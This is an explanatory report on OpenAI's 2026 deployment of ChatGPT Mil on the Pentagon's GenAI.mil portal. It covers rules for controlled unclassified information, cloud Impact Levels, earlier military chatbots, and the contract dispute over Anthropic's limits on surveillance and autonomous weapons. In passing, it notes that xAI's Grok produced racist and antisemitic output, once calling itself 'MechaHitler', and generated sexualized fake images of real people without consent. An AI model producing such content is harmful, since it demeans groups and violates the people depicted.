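# OpenAI's plan to put ChatGPT on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July 2026, and what followed

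## What GenAI.mil is and what "sensitive but unclassified" means

GenAI.mil is the website where US military staff use commercial AI models at work. On 16 June 2026 Mohammed Husain, an OpenAI official, told a conference in Arlington, Virginia, that ChatGPT would go live on the site in "early July", according to Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (2026). It opened on 31 August, about eight weeks later than Husain had said, under the name ChatGPT Mil.

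GenAI.mil belongs to the Department of Defense, the federal department that runs the armed forces, often called the Pentagon after its headquarters. The Trump administration has called it the Department of War since a 2025 executive order. Recent announcements mostly use the new name, while older security rules and much of the press use the old one.

### The portal and its users

GenAI.mil is a web portal where Pentagon staff open AI products that several companies have adapted for government use. Each product runs on a large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and writes answers to requests. When the portal opened in December 2025, it had one product, Google's Gemini for Government. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article by Lopez for the department's news service, reported that it had three by September 2026: Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok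 for Government, a version of the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

The department opened the portal to military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, and it says ChatGPT Mil can serve more than three million people. It is unclear whether that figure includes contractors, since Fortune (2026) gives about the same number for a workforce of military members and civilians.

Nobody outside that group can log in. According to Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, users need a common access card and must be on the department's nonclassified network. The card is the department's standard identity card, with a chip that a computer reads at login. The network, NIPRNet, carries the department's everyday unclassified traffic and reaches the public internet through gateways the department controls. Marines must also use a government-issued computer.

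GenAI.mil looks much like a commercial chatbot. The user types a request into a chat window and gets a written answer, under a green banner with reminders of what may and may not be shared on the site. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a January message to all Marines, lists the portal's other functions at the time. Users could upload PDF, Word and plain-text files and ask questions about them. The software answers these through retrieval-augmented generation, which searches the files for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The portal could also search the web, carry out longer research tasks and save old conversations. In the same message, the Marine Corps warns that the answers may be wrong, biased or incomplete, and holds users accountable for anything they make with them.

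The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs the portal. Lane's *Hanscom-based Cyber and Networks division key to AI innovation* quotes Major Gage Egierski, who manages AI programs for the Air Force, crediting the launch to the CDAO and "its AI Rapid Capabilities Cell." The Department of War's launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), instead places the cell in the department's research and engineering office. The Marine Corps sends questions about the portal to a CDAO mailbox, so the distinction hardly matters to a user with a problem.

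### Controlled unclassified information

Defense One described the coming ChatGPT as a model for "sensitive but unclassified work". The official term is controlled unclassified information, or CUI. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) builds and secures much of the Pentagon's computing. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines CUI as information that the federal government creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or specifically permits an agency to protect.

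Officials classify a document when they judge that its release would damage national security, and they mark it CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. Executive Order 13526 governs classified information, and Executive Order 13556 governs CUI. The same piece of information cannot be both, though a single document may contain some of each. Public information is information that the government has cleared for anyone to read. Some unclassified material is neither public nor CUI, and DISA thinks a user name and password may be enough to protect it.

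Buying and selling produce a great deal of CUI. In the Department of Defense's registry of CUI categories, the entry *General Procurement and Acquisition* covers cost and pricing data, labor rates, contractors' bids and technical data that a contractor has marked as proprietary. Another entry, *Source Selection*, adds facts that would help a rival bidder, such as how many bids have come in and from whom. Personal data is another large category. The Department of the Navy (2026) tells staff who have to fax such data to use a cover sheet marked "CUI PRVCY". CUI is mostly records that any large organization would want to keep private, plus some sensitive but unclassified military planning.

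### What staff may not enter

The permission to use CUI on GenAI.mil has exceptions, and at first not everyone knew the rules. DefenseScoop quoted a senior enlisted leader in the Air Force who complained that the tool had arrived by email with no training and had decided not to use it for now. The department offered free training from the start, so the complaint may reflect how quickly the launch reached the ranks more than a lack of available training.

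Six weeks after the launch, the Marine Corps issued an order allowing Marines, and the civilians and contractors who work with them, to process CUI on GenAI.mil. The order bars them from entering personally identifiable information, protected health information or anything classified. The Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a plain-language guide to the order, lists examples of what they may not enter, including Social Security numbers, dates of birth, home addresses, medical records and claims under the military's health insurance. It also warns of disciplinary action for anyone who submits them. Neither the examples nor the warning appears in the order itself. The order applies to the Marine Corps, not to the Army or the Air Force. It covers the whole portal, although Gemini was the only model there when the Marine Corps issued it.

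Personal data is CUI, as the Navy's fax sheet shows, yet a platform approved for CUI is closed to it. DISA's guide helps explain why. Under its rules for the lower of its two CUI levels, some types of CUI, such as privacy information, may need a further assessment before they go into a cloud service. Approval for CUI means that a system is secure enough to hold it, but a particular use of somebody's medical file could still be improper.

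A July order, the Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* (2026), makes the same distinction. It requires a privacy impact assessment and an approval for each specific use of personal or health data, whatever accreditation the platform has. Projects built on GenAI.mil and similar platforms can therefore seek approval to use such data. The order does not withdraw the January rule, so Marines should still keep files such as a spreadsheet of home addresses out of the chat window.

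### The Impact Levels

The department assigns cloud services an Impact Level based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm would follow if someone stole it, altered it or made it unavailable. The four levels are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because DISA reduced the original six by merging level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

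Much of the difference between levels is who else may use the same machines. Cloud companies usually put many customers on shared hardware and keep them apart with software, which DISA calls virtual or logical separation. Physical separation means using different servers, storage and network equipment. DISA worries that a software flaw could let one customer reach another's data, or that police with a warrant for one customer's files might seize a disk that also holds military data.

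| Level | Data | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and low-sensitivity unclassified information that is not CUI | The cloud may be open to businesses and the public. DISA accepts the government-wide security standard for moderate-risk systems and assesses nothing further |
| 4 | CUI and other nonpublic mission data | Mostly government bodies and their contractors, sometimes other businesses. Strong virtual separation, with monitoring for breaches |
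| 5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified data from national security systems | Defense Department and other federal users only. Virtual separation among them, physical separation from everyone else |
| 6 | Classified information up to SECRET | Dedicated, self-contained infrastructure in a facility approved for classified work, physically separate from nonfederal users |

A national security system, in the row for level 5, is a government system used for purposes such as intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. Its data must be kept at level 5 or higher even when it is unclassified. For ordinary CUI, the official responsible for the information chooses between levels 4 and 5. The department certifies all the tools on GenAI.mil at level 5 (IL5), so their certification exceeds what much everyday CUI requires.

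The table makes the level 5 requirement for physical separation look firmer than it is. Elsewhere in the same guide, DISA allows logical separation from clouds outside the department at levels 2, 4 and 5. The two passages are consistent if the outside cloud serves another federal agency, but they conflict if it serves a private company. DISA also marks its level 5 requirements as under review. The physical separation requirement is probably the one to follow, but below level 6 it covers only the hardware and the network, so level 5 servers can be in the same data center as commercial ones.

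Pentagon announcements sometimes also mention an "Impact Level 7". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a release about deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, uses the term without defining it. DISA's January 2025 guide defines only levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and leaves work above SECRET to other policies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls level 7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", which seems to be the fullest public description. The agreements cover classified networks, not GenAI.mil, although the Marine Corps lists a version of the portal for higher networks among future plans.

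### A draft contract

Suppose a civilian employee at a supply depot is drafting a contract for truck parts. The draft contains one bidder's prices and labor rates, so it carries the marking CUI//SP-PROCURE. The National Archives' *CUI Category*, the government-wide registry entry for procurement, ties that marking to federal acquisition rules and lists penalties for misuse. "SP" stands for "specified", which means the underlying rules set their own handling requirements. The employee wants a model to pull the delivery terms out of forty pages. This is an ordinary request, and Google Cloud (2025) listed extracting key terms from statements of work as an example of what Gemini would do on the portal.

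Pasting the draft into the public ChatGPT would break federal policy. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees the handling of classified information and CUI. Its March 2026 notice (ISOO, 2026) prohibits agency staff from entering CUI into an AI system that is internet-enabled, connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or connected to an environment without the required protections. At least the first two conditions apply to the public ChatGPT. The problem is where the text goes, so a better model or a more discreet employee would make no difference. On the day ChatGPT Mil opened, a defense official told Nextgov that CUI "cannot be on a commercial model" and that the military version therefore runs in a separate environment (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

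The draft may go into ChatGPT Mil because the Department of War has accredited that service for CUI at level 5. DISA's rules require the servers to be under US jurisdiction and prohibit sharing them with private customers. The department retains ownership of its data, and the company may use it only as the contract allows.

Whether ISOO's ban on anything "Internet-enabled" applies to GenAI.mil presumably depends on the accreditation of the environment, not merely on whether it has an internet connection. The ban is loosely worded and, read literally, could include GenAI.mil because Gemini can search the web there. But later in the notice ISOO describes systems that take in outside information without passing the user's own text beyond a set boundary, and calls them common in regulated settings. A portal that searches the web without letting the contract out would fit that description.

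The employee still has to check the draft before uploading it. The department's examples of procurement CUI include the bidder's name, address and phone number. A small bidder's address may be a home address, which the employee would have to remove first under the Marine Corps rule. If the draft had a SECRET annex, for example on which units were to receive the parts, the annex could not go into GenAI.mil at all.

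## From OpenAI's first Pentagon contract to the February 2026 agreement

Less than three years before ChatGPT Mil opened, OpenAI's rules forbade military use of its models. Until 10 January 2024, the company's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then rewrote the page without announcing the change, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new text dropped the words "military and warfare" but still prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and still gave developing or using weapons as an example of harm.

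Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. Felix added that some national security work fitted OpenAI's mission, such as cybersecurity tools it planned to build with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the narrower wording would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new policy emphasized legality over safety, and that much of warfare is lawful. The same objection applies to the Pentagon's later demand for "all lawful uses" of the AI it buys.

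The old ban may never have had much effect. OpenAI declined in 2023 to say whether it would enforce the ban, and The Intercept found customized versions of ChatGPT that suggested US military staff were already using the service to speed up their paperwork.

### The 2025 contracts

OpenAI's first big Pentagon contract came on 16 June 2025. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists it as a $200 million "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement". Such agreements fall outside most of the usual federal purchasing rules, and the Pentagon often uses them to try out new technology. OpenAI was to develop prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", "enterprise" being the Pentagon's term for office work. The CDAO managed the contract and expected the work to finish in July 2026.

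In its announcement the same day, OpenAI (2025) described the work in milder terms, as a pilot program to find out how AI could transform the department's "administrative operations". Its examples were health care for service members and their families, data on programs and purchases, and cyber defense. Every use had to comply with OpenAI's usage policies. In Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), an OpenAI official said these policies prohibited using the technology to develop or use weapons. OpenAI did not use the word "warfighting", but the two descriptions can both be true, since plenty of warfighting involves no weapon.

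Neither side gave much detail about what OpenAI would build. A CDAO official told Breaking Defense that the company would "prototype agentic workflows", meaning software agents that complete routine multi-step tasks with some independence. The contract did not give all Pentagon staff a chatbot, and the plan for GenAI.mil came later.

The $200 million was a ceiling, and the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 at the start, about 1% of it. Breaking Defense thought the one-year schedule set the deal apart from technology contracts that spread a headline figure over many years and guarantee only a small part of it. That distinction had weakened by the end of March 2026, when HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract records, showed that the end date had moved to June 2027 and the total committed was still about $2 million. The most the agreement could pay under its recorded terms had risen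 by one dollar, to $1,999,999. Officials could still add money, but on this record, the contract that many news reports valued at $200 million was worth about $2 million nine months after it began.

In July 2025, the CDAO announced awards of up to $200 million each to OpenAI and three of its rivals, Anthropic, Google and xAI, to develop agentic workflows "across a variety of mission areas" (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI's award seems to be the June agreement, not a second one. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that the Pentagon had not specified which missions the work would support. xAI was an awkward choice that week because an update to its chatbot Grok had recently led it to produce racist and antisemitic comments and, in one case, to call itself "MechaHitler".

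Khlaaf also criticized these contracts in comments on the AI Now Institute's website. Khlaaf argued that independent assessment had always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, and that the Pentagon was treating commercial popularity as a reason to speed up despite known risks. Khlaaf conceded that some research projects may not need such assessment. The awards might have been exempt because they paid for prototypes, but Khlaaf considered assessment necessary because the CDAO had said the awards addressed "critical national security challenges".

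### The chatbots the services already had

The Pentagon had already set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO in August 2023 to study the uses and risks of large language models. The task force finished in December 2024 and, according to Breaking Defense, effectively endorsed the technology, with many technical and procedural precautions. By then the military services had begun to build or buy their own chatbots.

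The most widely used was NIPRGPT, named after NIPRNet, the network it ran on. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) built it and opened it in June 2024 as an experiment, free to users and their units. AFRL's *U.S. Department of the Air Force Launches NIPRGPT* (2024) presents it as a way for staff to try generative AI with adequate safeguards. More than 80,000 people from the Air Force and Space Force tried it within three months, and 700,000 from across the Pentagon used it in total, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The Army blocked it from Army networks in April 2025 over concerns about cybersecurity and data handling, and some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting money on something they already sold.

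A month later the Army launched its own service, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace. It runs on Ask Sage, a commercial product that offers models from several companies, and the Army accredited it for CUI. Users had 30 days free. After that their organizations had to supply tokens, the units AI companies use to measure and price a model's work, under a contract with a $49 million ceiling. U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025), which was generated with the Workspace from prompts, lists "Azure OpenAI Gov" among the models. This is Microsoft's government version of OpenAI's models. Some soldiers could therefore use OpenAI's technology on sensitive unclassified work more than a year before ChatGPT Mil opened, though not under the ChatGPT name.

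The article's main evidence for the tool is that the Army used it to update 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week. At ten minutes each, people would have needed 50,000 hours. The article converts this to 5.7 years, which assumes someone working day and night. At about 2,000 working hours a year, it would take one person 25 years. The Army did not say how many descriptions staff had to correct afterward, so it is hard to know how much time the tool saved.

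The military also had another chatbot, CamoGPT, and the CDAO had built models into some of its data platforms. In July 2025, alongside the awards to the four companies, the CDAO opened the Army's Workspace to the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, which run operations around the world. The Army was blocking another service's chatbot at the time.

### Why the Pentagon wanted one portal

Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and its chief technology officer. His directorate took control of the CDAO in August 2025. Vincent (2025) reported in *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale* that the office had lost many senior leaders and technical staff in the Trump administration's workforce cuts, and that Michael told reporters of a "recruiting binge" to refill it.

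Michael argued for a single portal partly because of the money going into AI. Few ordinary consumers had access to AI when the Pentagon created the CDAO, but by late 2025 four companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and Michael wanted the office to deliver their products. Michael also thought staff would learn the tools only if they had them at hand, and compared the moment to the arrival of the first touchscreen phones, whose buyers wondered where the keyboard had gone, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *GenAI.mil Makes Debut as DOW Pushes Commercial AI at Scale*. In June 2026, Michael told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, that before the portal, staff did not know where to go for AI, what they could use it for or what the rules were, DefenseScoop (2026) reported.

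The patchwork of service chatbots supports that account. But Michael went further, saying at the launch that the department had "very little to show" for the past five years. At the Hudson Institute, he put the number of AI users in December at just 80,000, while NIPRGPT alone had reached 700,000 people. His figure probably covers regular users and NIPRGPT's everyone who had ever logged in, but a reach of 700,000 still makes his assessment too harsh. The better argument for a common portal was that the services were buying the same thing several times over under different rules. Collen Roller, who founded NIPRGPT, welcomed GenAI.mil and hoped it would make powerful commercial models easier to get.

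### The launch of 9 December 2025

Many staff first learned of GenAI.mil from a pop-up on their work computers that read "I want YOU to use AI". In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, a senior Army official recalled colleagues wondering whether somebody had hacked them. Others suspected a cybersecurity test. Posters of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pointing at the viewer like Uncle Sam, and an email from Hegseth, convinced them the pop-up was real.

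In his memo to the force, Hegseth promised that Gemini would be the first of several products, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). A menu on the site suggested that Grok, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude would follow.

Hegseth told staff to start at once. "I expect every member of the department to log in, learn it," the email read, and Lopez quoted him as wanting AI to be "your teammate". The senior Army official took this as a department-wide mandate, unlike earlier AI programs, which had felt optional. But the Air Force enlisted leader who complained about the lack of training did not feel forced and was waiting for specific instructions.

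Those who tried Gemini mostly used it for office work such as emails, memos, award packages and performance reviews. An infantry corporal used it to write standard operating procedures for an entire company, starting from an outline and telling the model exactly what to include. Its draft raised points the corporal had not considered, and superiors were impressed. A reservist got weaker results with 60-day training plans, which lacked the proper doctrinal terms and contained some generic filler. The Army official thought Gemini was one of the best models the department had supplied, perhaps the best. These are a few anonymous accounts from the first days, so they are better evidence of what people tried than of how well the tool worked.

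The sharpest complaint was about Gemini's sources. The Pentagon had promoted Gemini's connection to Google Search as a way to make answers reliable and reduce invented facts. A defense official familiar with the military's earlier chatbots told DefenseScoop that drawing on web content was "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". The older tools usually searched documents that users had chosen, so a planner could limit the model to the relevant manuals. Gemini drew on saved web pages unless the user switched that off, and the official doubted that beginners would know to look for the setting. Web search helps with a general question about a supplier or a country, but somebody checking a maintenance procedure needs only the current manual. Google pointed DefenseScoop to a document on how it selects sources but did not answer specific questions.

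The same official said people were furious that GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, which the Air Force was about to close. DefenseScoop reported that a memo set the shutdown for 31 December 2025, months earlier than planned, and told users to move their work and data to GenAI.mil or another approved system.

Staff also had unanswered questions about who could read their prompts, how long the system kept them and whether the companies would train commercial models on them. Some asked whether a model should help assess risks at a rifle range or analyze the weather for a drone flight, and who would be to blame if an unnoticed error injured someone. The corporal wanted human leaders to keep making the decisions, and said it would be worrying to see officers rely on AI for them in wartime. Michael's office did not answer DefenseScoop's detailed questions before publication.

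### The agreement with xAI

The Pentagon signed up xAI as its second supplier on 22 December, less than two weeks after the launch. The Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* gave a target of "early 2026" for putting Grok on the portal, at Impact Level 5 like Gemini. Users would also get real-time information from X, Elon Musk's social network, which is unlikely to have reassured anyone who already thought web pages too unreliable for military work.

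Hegseth narrowed the target date in a January speech at the Texas headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. He said Grok would "go live later this month", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Grok had just drawn worldwide criticism for generating sexualized fake images of real people without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked it, and Britain's online safety regulator had opened an investigation, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026).

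Hegseth had said Grok would go live in January, but it opened on 31 August, the same day as ChatGPT Mil. So the Pentagon had already missed one public date for adding a model to GenAI.mil by the time OpenAI gave its own date in June.

### The AI Acceleration Strategy

The SpaceX speech accompanied a six-page memorandum, dated 9 January, in which Hegseth directs the military to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). It names seven "Pace-Setting Projects": three for warfighting, two for intelligence and two for office work. The warfighting projects include one to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI and one for AI agents that help manage battles. GenAI.mil is one of the office projects and is meant to give the department's three million military and civilian staff "America's world-leading AI models" at every level of classification. The other is to work out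 how to build and deploy AI agents for such work.

In the memo, Hegseth ordered the CDAO to set up a schedule with AI companies that would let the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The ability to do this was to be a "primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases.

Thirty days is very short by the Pentagon's standards. Before staff may use a system, an official must grant it an authorization to operate, which formally accepts its security risks. Hegseth listed these authorizations among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with testing, certification and contracting rules. One remedy was reciprocity, which lets one part of the department rely on another's authorization instead of repeating the review. Another was a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute. According to the memo, "the risks of not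 moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system does what people intend.

The memo's 30 days start when a company releases a model to the public, not when it signs an agreement, so they are a poor standard for judging the more than six months between the February announcement and ChatGPT's opening. The rule seems to assume that a company is already on the platform and only needs to update its product. It sets no limit for adding a new company, which may take much more work. The fairer test is how old the models on the portal are once ChatGPT is running there.

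Two other instructions mattered for OpenAI. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which would remove the sellers' own limits on lawful military use. The CDAO also had to measure how much people used each AI system and how it affected their work. Project funding would depend largely on those measurements, which gave everyone involved a reason to advertise user numbers.

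When the department announced the strategy on 12 January, it named Gemini and Grok as examples of models for GenAI.mil but did not mention ChatGPT. Hegseth also chose Cameron Stanley, an Air Force veteran who had recently worked in the private sector, as the new head of the CDAO.

DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported that by early February every branch except the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, had adopted GenAI.mil as its main AI platform. The Navy made it mandatory, but the Army let staff keep some access to the models they already had. This difference mattered more than it seemed to at the time, because an airman who had relied on NIPRGPT now had only Gemini on the portal, while a soldier with an Ask Sage account could probably still choose among several companies' models.

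### The announcements of 9 February 2026

OpenAI and the Pentagon announced their agreement on the same Monday, each on its own website. The Pentagon's release, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, is mostly about the portal, which it says over a million people had used in two months and which had not gone down once. Officials described a partnership "to integrate ChatGPT into GenAI.mil" and make OpenAI's models available to all three million staff, but said almost nothing about what staff would use them for.

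OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) was more specific, listing uses such as summarizing and analyzing policy documents, drafting and reviewing contracting materials, writing internal reports and compliance checklists, and helping with research, planning and administration. Any large organization has paperwork like this, and people had given Gemini much the same work in December. The terms "mission support" and "planning" are broad enough to include more, though the approval covered only unclassified work.

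OpenAI promised a custom version of ChatGPT in "authorized government cloud infrastructure", separate from the public service. Data from GenAI.mil would stay in the government environment, and OpenAI would not use it to train or improve its "public or commercial models". This addressed one of the fears from December, that a soldier's prompt might shape a product anybody could use. The promise does not mention models that OpenAI might build only for the government, and the company did not say how long it would keep prompts or which officials could read them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* noted that the Pentagon's release did not address data leaks or factual errors.

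OpenAI said that it had built protections into both the model and the platform, "supporting all lawful uses", but did not describe those protections. When it announced the CDAO pilot eight months earlier, it had said that every use must follow its usage policies. The February page does not mention those policies. Two days later, Jeans and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that OpenAI had agreed to remove many of its usual restrictions on users while keeping some guardrails, and that Google and xAI had made similar deals. OpenAI told Reuters the agreement covered only unclassified use on GenAI.mil. Anything beyond that would need a new or amended agreement.

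Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave a launch date or a price. OpenAI wrote that it "will deploy" ChatGPT, and the Pentagon wrote that ChatGPT "will be made available".

Some coverage nevertheless treated ChatGPT as already available on the portal. Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI had made a custom version available there. The headline of Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* correctly used the future tense, but the article described the site as "now deploying" ChatGPT and counted Claude as the only one of the four companies' models not yet available there. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reported that Grok had already joined Gemini. In June, The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* still wrongly described both ChatGPT and Grok as available on the portal.

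ChatGPT and Grok both launched on GenAI.mil on 31 August, according to a September article by Lopez for the department's own news service. DefenseScoop reported on 31 August that the portal had until then offered only Google's Gemini. It was easy to assume in the spring that ChatGPT was already available there, because Hegseth's January date for Grok had passed without any public correction and OpenAI's page described GenAI.mil as "used by 3 million" people, when the Pentagon had counted about one million.

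## The dispute over permitted military uses

The GenAI.mil menu listed Anthropic's Claude in December. On 9 February, an official would tell Breaking Defense only that the site might "potentially" get a fourth model, and Claude was still missing when ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August. According to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, a dispute over contract terms had derailed the plan to add Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out two military uses of Claude, but the Pentagon wanted no limits beyond the law.

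The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over usage restrictions, not security. The fullest public account of how it began is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. The government had cleared Claude for data at Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, six months before GenAI.mil opened. Anthropic also had a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. When the two sides started discussing Claude for GenAI.mil in fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

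### The two limits

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions. Its terms for the Pentagon were already looser than its public ones and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But the company would not give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines choose and attack targets without a person making the decision.

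Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's objections to autonomous weapons and surveillance in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, between December and early March. He considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. His objection to surveillance was partly legal. He thought AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would do little to reassure him. He also thought Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

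The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier having any say in the matter. In his January memo, Hegseth put the order for "any lawful use" contract language under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". That month he also criticized AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars", a remark aimed at Anthropic, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

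In a court declaration, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Waiting for a company's decision would be impractical for an officer in the middle of an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond the usage policy itself, so the "approval role" Michael complained about seems to have been an offer to make exceptions.

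The Pentagon's case does not depend on that phone call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. A planner cannot know in advance what a company will count as "mass surveillance", even if the company never objects.

### The last week of February

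Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

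Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate the company. He also wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

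The paperwork came afterward. Michael approved a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

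Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban than the one in Hegseth's post. They told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude on work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal briefing. Contractors could also use it as a tool to write software for the Pentagon's national security systems, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. The lawyers conceded that no statute supported the order to cut all business ties.

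### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's talks publicly collapsed. It covers classified networks and is separate from the GenAI.mil agreement of 9 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, sets out the terms, starting with three "red lines". The Pentagon would not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

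The first two red lines are close to the limits that Anthropic had just lost its business over. But the contract extracts on the same page are weaker. They let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". They forbid the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the ban does not apply where none of those requires it. The extracts also require AI in autonomous systems to go through rigorous testing under a 2023 Pentagon directive, which suggests that the department can have such systems.

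The original surveillance clause has the same structure. When the Pentagon handles private information for intelligence purposes, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, and with several intelligence laws and directives. It may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". It also may not use the system for domestic law enforcement, except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and by other laws. Most of this restates rules that already bound the Pentagon, whereas Anthropic had wanted two bans that would hold whatever the law allowed.

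OpenAI put more weight on how it would run the system. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone. It kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, the safeguards around and inside the model, including classifiers that check requests or answers for forbidden uses. OpenAI could run and update these classifiers itself. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would work with the government. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

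On 2 March the company announced new language in its agreement that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI presented the new language as a clarification of its principles, but the part on purchased data looks like a real gain, because it covers a practice that the first version left to existing law. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still do not address one of Amodei's concerns, that a model may gather more about people than anyone meant it to.

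About 70 OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter in solidarity with the company's rival, Anthropic, according to 3DTested's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo that the company shared Anthropic's red lines and wanted to help "de-escalate". In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The letter and the brief were protests against the treatment of Anthropic, so they are not much evidence of what staff thought of OpenAI's contract.

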